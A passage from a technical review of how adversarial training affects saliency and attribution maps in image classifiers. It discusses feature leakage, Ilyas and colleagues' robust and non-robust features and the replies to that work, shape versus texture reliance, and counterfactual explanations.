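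S = Σ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)], for i = 1 to 5

A number now affects the score only if its size exceeds one-third. Under the same attack, x₃ contributes 0.95 and each of the others contributes −0.05, so the score is 0.75 and the predicted class is correct. On the original input, the gradient is 3 for x₃ and zero for every other number, so the leakage disappears.

Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as this example suggests. The standard network gave equal weight to all five positions, while a network with a training budget of 0.35 highlighted only the position with the signal.

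Shah and colleagues could not prove that adversarial training leads to such a threshold. Their conjecture that the formula above is the max-margin solution for budgets close to 0.5 fails for five positions. At a budget of 0.45, x₃ contributes 0.65 and the other four contribute −1.4 in total, so the attack succeeds, although a threshold of 0.45 would withstand it. The idea of a threshold still explains why the robust network's map is clean.

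In this example, adversarial training improves the saliency map by changing the classifier. The map still measures sensitivity, but the robust network is sensitive only where the input contains a signal, so sensitivity is a better guide to contribution. A large change elsewhere, such as a new digit in the null block, could still alter the prediction, and the map doesn't show this.

### Leakage in other attribution methods

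Integrated gradients would avoid the leakage in the ten-number example. With a baseline of zero, the four unused positions stay at zero along the path, so their attributions are zero. BlockMNIST is harder, because the lines in the null block differ from a black baseline and can receive nonzero attributions.

Shah and colleagues found that integrated gradients and SmoothGrad highlighted the null block in standard networks, and SmoothGrad did so at all three noise levels they tried. Both methods highlighted only the digit when the digit was always at the top or when the network was robust. The evidence is example maps rather than measurements.

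The same happened with occlusion, which covers part of the image and records how the output changes, without using gradients. If occlusion highlights the null block, covering that block must change the output, even though it rarely changes the predicted class. The standard network therefore seems to respond to large changes in the null block as well as tiny ones, and to that extent the untidy map is faithful. The network might, for example, use the pattern in the null block to tell which block contains the digit.

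"Unimportant" is therefore ambiguous, because the network's output can depend on the null block even though the block contains no information about the class. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of the word and tests saliency maps and integrated gradients against one of them, which concerns the model's function at a particular input.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, measured leakage on BlockMNIST with integrated gradients. Their measure is the average ℓ2 length of the attributions in the null block, so lower is better. Accuracy is in per cent:

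| Training | Leakage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97 | 28.05 |
| Penalty on the logit gradient | 3.461 | 94.56 | 21.14 |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.259 | 93.05 | 29.36 |

PGD training reduced leakage by 37% but did not remove it. The penalty on the logit gradient made the network more robust but hardly reduced leakage, so Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness isn't enough to suppress leakage. Their result is less favourable than the maps Shah and colleagues show, but the PGD model was only moderately robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

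The measure also depends on the overall size of the attributions. If adversarial training halved every attribution in the image, leakage would halve even though the null block's share of the total stayed the same. That share would be a better measure for comparing models.

Yang and colleagues' own penalty acts on the gradient of log Σ exp(S_c), where the sum runs over all classes. Adding the same function g to every logit adds exactly g to this quantity, so the penalty discourages a shared term even though it doesn't affect the predictions. If the standard model's logits contain such a term, removing it could reduce the measured leakage without changing how the model decides.

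Model correction can reduce leakage without adversarial training. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports leakage of 3.597 for a standard model with 99.17% accuracy. Correcting the model with a single cleaned image greatly reduced leakage with no loss of accuracy.

### Do the results carry over to photographs?

BlockMNIST resembles object recognition in that the informative part can appear in different places, but it is otherwise much simpler. The digit and the null block never overlap, the null pattern never changes, and a robust network is as accurate as a standard one. In photographs, the background often carries information about the class, and adversarial training usually lowers accuracy.

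Feature leakage also can't fully explain the benchmark results if it depends only on objects changing position. The clothes in Fashion-MNIST are centred, yet the standard model's map did no better than a random one. Leakage could still occur there because informative details, such as sleeves and straps, vary between garments.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (Kim, Seo and Jeon, 2019) tested the gradients of robust models on CIFAR-10 before DiffROAR. It used ROAR and *KAR* ("keep and retrain"), which removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead of the highest. If a map is good, accuracy should fall a lot in ROAR and only a little in KAR. The paper trained models at many perturbation budgets and, for both the loss gradient and gradient × input, compared the whole accuracy curve with that of a random ranking.

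Scores generally rose with the budget, except for the plain gradient of ℓ2-trained models in KAR. ℓ2-trained models were better at identifying important pixels for a given accuracy, while ℓ∞-trained models were better at identifying unimportant ones. This fits their maps, which were smooth for ℓ2 and sparse but broken up for ℓ∞.

Accuracy on ordinary images fell almost steadily as the scores rose. The standard network reached only 73.6% accuracy, so the size of the trade-off may differ for stronger classifiers. Kim, Seo and Jeon conclude that adversarial training makes gradients better reflect the network's internal representation, but their tests rely on retraining, so they have the same limitation as DiffROAR.

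### Twelve ImageNet networks

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, compared nine attribution methods on twelve ImageNet networks, including standard and robust versions of five architectures. They used 2,000 photographs per architecture that both versions classified correctly. The *pointing game* checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the object. A stricter test draws a box from the map and counts it as correct if the area it shares with the human's box is more than half their combined area. The table shows the change from the standard to the robust version, in per cent:

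| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Saliency, pointing | IG, pointing | Saliency, box | IG, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 → 39.8 | 76.5 → 79.9 | 81.6 → 81.3 | 43.0 → 46.3 | 43.9 → 36.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 → 50.9 | 76.4 → 85.8 | 83.2 → 86.8 | 48.3 → 52.5 | 47.5 → 48.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 56.3 | 64.5 → 86.2 | 72.3 → 86.7 | 36.5 → 54.1 | 40.6 → 51.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 → 66.1 | 66.2 → 86.0 | 76.0 → 87.2 | 36.0 → 56.1 | 42.4 → 46.5 |
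| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 → 50.4 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 83.1 → 84.6 | 47.3 → 50.6 | 46.3 → 46.1 |

Saliency maps located the object better on robust networks than on standard ones in all ten comparisons, and integrated gradients did so in seven. In the pointing game, integrated gradients scored 4 to 10 points higher than saliency maps on the standard networks, but at most 1.5 points higher on the robust ones. In the box test, saliency maps did better than integrated gradients on every robust network. Robust training therefore removes much of integrated gradients' advantage in locating objects.

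A map can highlight the object without showing what the network used. Results were also less consistent for methods that don't rely on input gradients. RISE, which combines the network's outputs for thousands of randomly masked images, did better in the box test on all five robust networks. Extremal perturbation, which searches for the most influential area, did worse on all five. Overall, Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant difference in localisation between robust and standard networks for methods based on masking or late-layer activations. This suggests that some of the improvement in gradient maps comes from more readable gradients rather than greater reliance on the object.

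They also tested faithfulness by deleting pixels in order of importance and, separately, by adding them to a blank image. Robust networks always did better with deletion and standard networks with insertion, probably because robust networks are less confident. Their average probability for the target class was between 0.41 and 0.66, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 for standard networks.

Suppose deletion reduces each network's probability to 50%, 10% and then 0% of its starting value. A standard network that starts at 0.9 averages 0.36 over the four points, while a robust one that starts at 0.5 averages 0.20. A lower average is better, so the robust network gets the better score even though both lost the same proportion. On the insertion test, the standard network has the advantage. Across the networks, average confidence and deletion scores had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues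 advise against using either test to compare models with different levels of confidence.

This warning also applies to later comparisons. *Smaller is Better* (2025) concludes from ROAD tests on traffic signs that ordinary models' maps are consistently less faithful, but the ROAD scores in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* were mixed. Both results may partly reflect how the models respond to altered images.

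The loss of accuracy may be partly avoidable. Nourelahi and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with *AdvProp*, a method that uses both ordinary and adversarial images. One version had 77.3% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly higher than the standard network's. Its saliency maps scored 75.6% in the pointing game and 48.9% in the box test. The improvement over the standard network was about half as large as with full adversarial training in the pointing game, and about 70% as large in the box test.

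### Other kinds of robustness and hidden cues

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) found that robust networks don't generally have more faithful maps, though their maps tend to be more plausible. But the networks it studied were robust because of noisy training images or a Bayesian design, not adversarial training. The test repeatedly adds a small multiple of the map to the image, and a faster fall in accuracy counts as a sign of faithfulness. This favours gradients, which by definition point in the direction of steepest change. Integrated gradients did no better than random noise, but they measure contributions relative to a baseline, and the result is only weak evidence about how well they do that.

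Even in image classification, a model with cleaner maps may still use misleading cues. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a finding by Moayeri and colleagues that adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features, which are linked to a class without being part of the object. With other kinds of data, adversarial training can make explanations less faithful, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

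The threshold in the ten-number example shows how a saliency map could miss such a cue. Suppose a robust model adds a fixed amount to the "husky" score whenever a photograph contains enough snow. Small changes to a snowy background then have no effect on the score, so the background is dark in the saliency map, even though replacing the snow with grass would lower the score. Integrated gradients from a black baseline could detect the cue, because the path crosses the threshold as the snow brightens. Replacing the background and measuring the change in the score would test for the cue directly.

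## What do the differences reveal about learned features?

Standard classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Robust classifiers rely more on outlines and other coarse structure. Experiments that don't use attribution maps give good evidence for both claims. It is less clear whether the speckle on a standard model's map shows those fragile patterns.

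### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is

- *useful* if it correlates with the label: E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
- *robustly useful* if some correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation: E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0
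- *useful but non-robust* if it is useful, but an attacker can make the correlation negative.

For example, in the artificial data with one reliable feature and 100 weak ones, the sum of the weak features is useful but non-robust. After scaling, its correlation with the label is 0.95, and an attack with ε = 0.6 changes this to −0.95.

Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature is very broad. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all the data. For example, one can take a robust feature and add a large multiple of a pixel that is black in every image. The new feature is just as useful, but an attacker can change it by brightening that pixel. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, makes a similar point about "contaminated" features,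 which are fragile only because they include something useless. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such features, but they argue from two experiments that the fragile patterns are themselves informative.

### Images rebuilt from a robust model's features

The aim of the first experiment was to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and then train in the ordinary way:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be its activations in the last layer before the output.
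2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random.
3. Change the random image over 1,000 gradient steps to make ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the image being changed.
4. Give x_r the label of x, and train a new network on these images without any attacks.

The random image has no connection with the label of x, so whatever remains of it can't help to predict that label. What does predict the label should be mostly what the robust model uses. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images from a standard model's activations. These are the accuracies on the original test images, in per cent:

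| Training | Clean | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.25 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the robust model | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, rebuilt from the standard model | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The control had no such effect, so the rebuilding process alone doesn't explain the gain. The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap is because rebuilt images differ from real ones. On rebuilt test images, accuracy under the weaker attack was 62.5%.

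In the control, images rebuilt from the standard model tended to look like the random starting image rather than x, yet a network trained on them classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

### Images with labels that look wrong

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make non-robust features the only useful ones. They altered each training image slightly, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 distance for CIFAR-10, so that a standard network would assign it a chosen wrong class, and then made that class its label. In one version they chose the class at random. In another they always chose the next class in the list, so they perturbed every dog image towards "frog" and gave it that label. To a person, the altered images look unchanged but mislabelled.

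They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet, which had nine classes here.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, random wrong label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, next class as label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

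The test with fixed labels is stricter. A network that learned from the visible shapes would label test photographs of dogs "frog" and get almost every image wrong. But on CIFAR-10, the network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%. The perturbations that push a dog towards "frog" must therefore contain something that also occurs in real photographs of frogs.

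When the perturbations came from a robust model, the result reversed. The new network predicted the correct class for 5.8% of the images and the next class for 65.5%. Small perturbations against the robust model evidently contained little that a new network could learn from.

### What the published replies found

The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to respond. In *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report that Goh and Nakkiran both began as sceptics but reproduced the relabelling result, and that no attempted replication failed.

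*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested a simpler explanation. Visible features start out uncorrelated with randomly chosen wrong labels, but an attack can shift those features slightly towards the new label. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the altered images. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random labels, so robust features explain some of that result, and more complex ones might explain a larger part. With fixed labels, which are the stricter test, it reached only 6.8%. That is below chance, so there is no sign that robust features explain the fixed-label result.

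*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images aren't perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concludes that both experiments are cases of *distillation*, in which a new model uses an old model's outputs to recover what the old one had learned.

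In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that this is distillation, but say that what gets distilled is features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a new network trained on that label learns the same association. Wallace's mechanism also can't work in quite the same way when the labels are fixed, because the true class alone determines each label. Anything the new network learns about the old one then has to come from the perturbation.

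Nakkiran's own experiment matters most for attribution maps, because it produced adversarial examples without useful features. The method searches for a perturbation that fools one network f while ten others, trained for the same task, still recognise the image. It minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where t is the target class and y the true one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time but gave the same wrong class on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the special perturbations, the new network gave the correct class for only 2.5% of test images and the shifted class for 75.9%. The perturbations had fooled f without teaching the new network anything about real photographs.

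Adversarial examples can arise even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 had memorised 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel were enough to alter its predictions on almost all test images. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features.

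### Outlines and textures

Robust models seem to rely on the shapes of objects instead of fragile patterns. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) compared ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small images in 200 classes) and Caltech-256 (larger photographs), using SmoothGrad maps of the logarithm of the class probability. The robust models' maps were sparser and followed the outlines of objects, even when the textures in the image had been replaced. Plain gradients were noisier but led to the same conclusion.

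Outlines on a map don't prove that a model recognises objects by shape, because gradients can trace edges even in an untrained network. Zhang and Zhu therefore also measured accuracy on three kinds of altered image:

- *Stylised* images have the texture of a randomly chosen painting, but keep the overall shapes.
- *Saturated* images have every pixel pushed towards black or white, which removes much of the texture and keeps the contours. A pixel value v becomes ½ + ½·sign(2v − 1)·|2v − 1|^(2/p). At p = 2 nothing changes. At p = 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and at p = 1,024 it becomes 0.998.
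- *Patch-shuffled* images consist of a grid of patches in random order, which destroys large shapes but keeps the texture within each patch.

Robust models are less accurate to begin with, so the comparison includes an undertrained standard model with about the same clean accuracy as the most robust one. For the altered images, the researchers counted only those whose originals the model had classified correctly. These are the results for Caltech-256, in per cent:

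| Test images | Standard | Undertrained standard | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 69.0 | 79.1 | 66.4 |
| Stylised | 16.8 | 9.8 | 22.1 | 19.8 |
| Saturated, p = 1,024 | 20.0 | 23.1 | 34.8 | 51.9 |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 patches | 84.8 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 58.1 |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 patches | 51.5 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 20.1 |

The robust models were more accurate than standard ones on images without texture, but less accurate on images without shape. The contrast was greater on Tiny ImageNet, where the model with ε = 8/255 reached 18.8% accuracy on stylised images, compared with 7.3% for the standard model, and 34.0% on saturated images, compared with 1.9%. The undertrained model's results rule out low accuracy as the explanation for these differences.

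The robust models rely on shape only relative to standard models, and they still failed on about four in five stylised images. Shuffling also creates new edges where the patches meet, which may confuse a model that depends on outlines. Another test suggests that the models differ partly in the scale of the features they use. After the researchers removed fine detail from the Caltech-256 images with a frequency filter, the robust model kept 71.1% accuracy and the standard one 15.8%. When they kept only fine detail, the robust model had 3.6% accuracy and the standard one 16.5%. A model that responds to coarse patterns of light and dark would pass many tests of shape, whether or not it represents shape in any richer sense.

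### Two readings of a noisy map

A standard model's speckled saliency map could accurately show that the model uses many weak patterns scattered over the image, or it could be an artefact of the gradient, with specks that have little to do with the evidence behind the prediction. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity in both cases. The disagreement is about whether that sensitivity reflects anything the model uses to recognise photographs.

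The relabelling experiment supports the first reading, because it shows that standard networks do use patterns that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues also give a simple model in which a strange-looking gradient is correct. The data in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ and −μ and the same variances. The best standard classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. If μ = (1, 0.2) and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the gradient is (1, 20). The larger weight on the second feature is justified, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the first feature's is only one. The gradient still looks wrong to anyone who expects it to point from one class to the other, since it is 76 degrees away from μ.

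With an ℓ2 budget, and for a slightly relaxed version of the attack, training replaces each variance σ² by

σ_r² = ½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + ¼σ⁴)

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. If 1/λ = 0.1, the variances become 1.19 and 0.137 and the gradient becomes (0.84, 1.46), which is 49 degrees from μ. The robust gradient looks more sensible, but each gradient is a perfect description of its own classifier.

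Other observations favour the artefact explanation. Gradients in standard networks change considerably between images that look identical. In the remove-and-retrain tests, the pixels with the largest gradients often carried less information about the class than those with the smallest. Feature leakage makes a map highlight places where the evidence appears in other images. Nakkiran describes the loss gradient as the sum of a "feature" component, which points towards real images of the target class, and a "random" component, which doesn't. Nakkiran's attack tries to follow only the random component, and it fools the network almost every time. So a standard network can be highly sensitive in directions that are no use for classifying photographs, and a saliency map doesn't show which specks belong to which component.

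The relabelling result also does not show that the specks on any one map are mainly useful features. Suppose all the perturbations towards "frog" share one faint pattern, and each also contains random noise ten times as strong. Any single perturbation would look like noise. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and averaging 5,000 perturbations would reduce the noise by a factor of about 71, leaving the pattern about seven times as strong as the remaining noise. A new network could therefore learn from such a dataset even though a map of one image would be nearly useless.

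The two readings are therefore compatible, and a typical map probably contains some of both. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. If so, even a speck that faithfully reflects what the model uses may be hard to separate from the visible object it accompanies. No experiment described here measures how much of a standard model's map is useful signal.

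### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging seems to offer a way to tell signal from noise, and it removes some noise. Suppose the slope at a pixel, at each point on the path used for integrated gradients, is a constant s plus noise of standard deviation σ. If the noise at any two points has correlation r, the average over m points is s plus noise with variance

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/m)

If r = 0, averaging over 100 points reduces the noise to a tenth of its original size. If r = 0.2, it reduces the noise only to 46%, and adding more points can't bring it below 45%. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients in a trained network were correlated from one step to the next. Averaging also doesn't generally remove a term that all the logits share, or the photograph's brightness.

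Averaging gradients along the path can leave a real dependence on many weak patterns unchanged, as it does in the linear model with 100 weak features. It can also hide a real dependence, because slopes of opposite sign can cancel even if the model responds to the pixel at every point on the path.

Averaging doesn't reliably show which specks in a map are artefacts and which reflect features the model uses. Zhang and Zhu averaged each of their maps over 100 noisy copies of the image, and the standard models' maps were still visibly noisier than the robust ones. Rapid changes in slope around the image therefore don't explain the whole difference between the models, though this may not hold for integrated gradients, which averages over points on a path from a baseline instead of noisy copies. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that methods such as SmoothGrad can hide features that a standard model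 uses.

### One model's map does not explain another's decision

A robust model's map and a standard model's map come from two different functions, so the robust model's clean map is not a better view of the features the standard model used. In the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, the standard network was right and the robust one wrong on at least 4% of the test images, so on those images the robust model's map explains a different answer from the one the standard model gave.

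Even when two models give the same answer, a map from one may not explain the other. If the network trained on dogs labeled "frog" correctly classifies a photograph of a frog, a robust model would probably give the same answer, with a map that traces the frog's outline. That map would look convincing as an explanation of the first network, but it would almost certainly be wrong, because that network's training linked frog shapes with the next class in the list, "horse". Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models depend on non-robust features, no explanation of them can be both faithful and meaningful to people. Getting an explanation that is both requires changing the training.

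### Robust models do not see as people do

The recognisable maps of robust models can suggest that these models perceive images much as people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested this in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, using images far from natural photographs. For each class, they considered every possible image that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passed 0.9.

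They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. One of their measures is the *participation ratio*,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along the j-th principal direction. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 3. Their other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours and gives only a lower bound for the networks.

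| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The images that a standard network confidently classifies as "cat" extend in almost all of the 3,072 possible dimensions, one for each value in an image. Across 18 networks, the dimension of this set fell as robust accuracy rose, but even for the most robust networks it remained far higher than that of natural images. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, a gap this large implies that the network classifies a vast number of images as "cat" that a person would not.

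Most samples looked like noise, including those from many robust networks. A network with 43.2% robust accuracy produced no recognisable samples for any class. One with 71.1% robust accuracy produced recognisable samples for the horse, dog and deer classes, which had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, respectively.

The sampling method affects these numbers. A slight change to a noise image is enough for a standard network to classify it as a cat, so the network's samples keep nearly all the variety of the starting noise. The threshold of 0.9 is also well above the 60–70% confidence that robust networks typically have in images they classify correctly. A lower threshold would admit more images, which might make the robust networks seem even less similar to people. Neither point weakens the main conclusion, because the networks do accept these images.

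The finding is compatible with clean saliency maps. A saliency map describes the effect of small changes to one photograph, and off-manifold robustness also concerns small changes of this kind. A network can respond sensibly to them and still classify a field of noise as a horse. "Perceptually aligned" therefore fairly describes many robust gradients on natural images, but not the network's behaviour in general.

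### Counterfactual images

Robust gradients can also help to explain standard models, provided that the standard model itself gives the verdict. A *counterfactual image* is a changed version of a photograph that a classifier puts in a different class, such as a cat altered until the classifier says "dog". The usual way to find one is to minimise

r(x\*, x) + c × L(f(x), y′)

where x\* is the original image, r a measure of distance, y′ the new class and c a constant. Adversarial examples solve the same problem, so without further constraints the answer is often an invisible perturbation.

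Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, measure distance with a robust ResNet-50. For a small change v to the image, the squared distance is

Σ_k w_k ‖J_k v‖²

J_k contains the gradients of all the activations in layer k with respect to the pixels, and w_k adjusts for the size of the layer. An image generator keeps the results realistic. The method first finds a short path, by this measure, from the original to a real image of the new class. It then moves the end of the path back towards the original as long as the classifier still predicts the new class. The classifiers being explained are standard VGG-19 networks.

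On photographs of animals, the method changed the predicted class 95% of the time, about as often as its four competitors. Its images were more realistic, scoring 8.3 on a common measure where lower is better, while the best competitor scored 12.7. On a version of the measure that uses robust features, the scores were 9.1 and 28.3, though that version may favour a method built on such features.

The distance measure can't exclude adversarial examples by itself, because a perturbation may fool the standard network but barely affect the robust one, which gives it a small distance. The generator and the decision to start from a real image of the new class must also help exclude them. The resulting counterfactual shows a recognisable change that is enough to alter the standard network's answer. A smaller, invisible change might alter it too, so the counterfactual doesn't show which features the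 network relied on in the original photograph.
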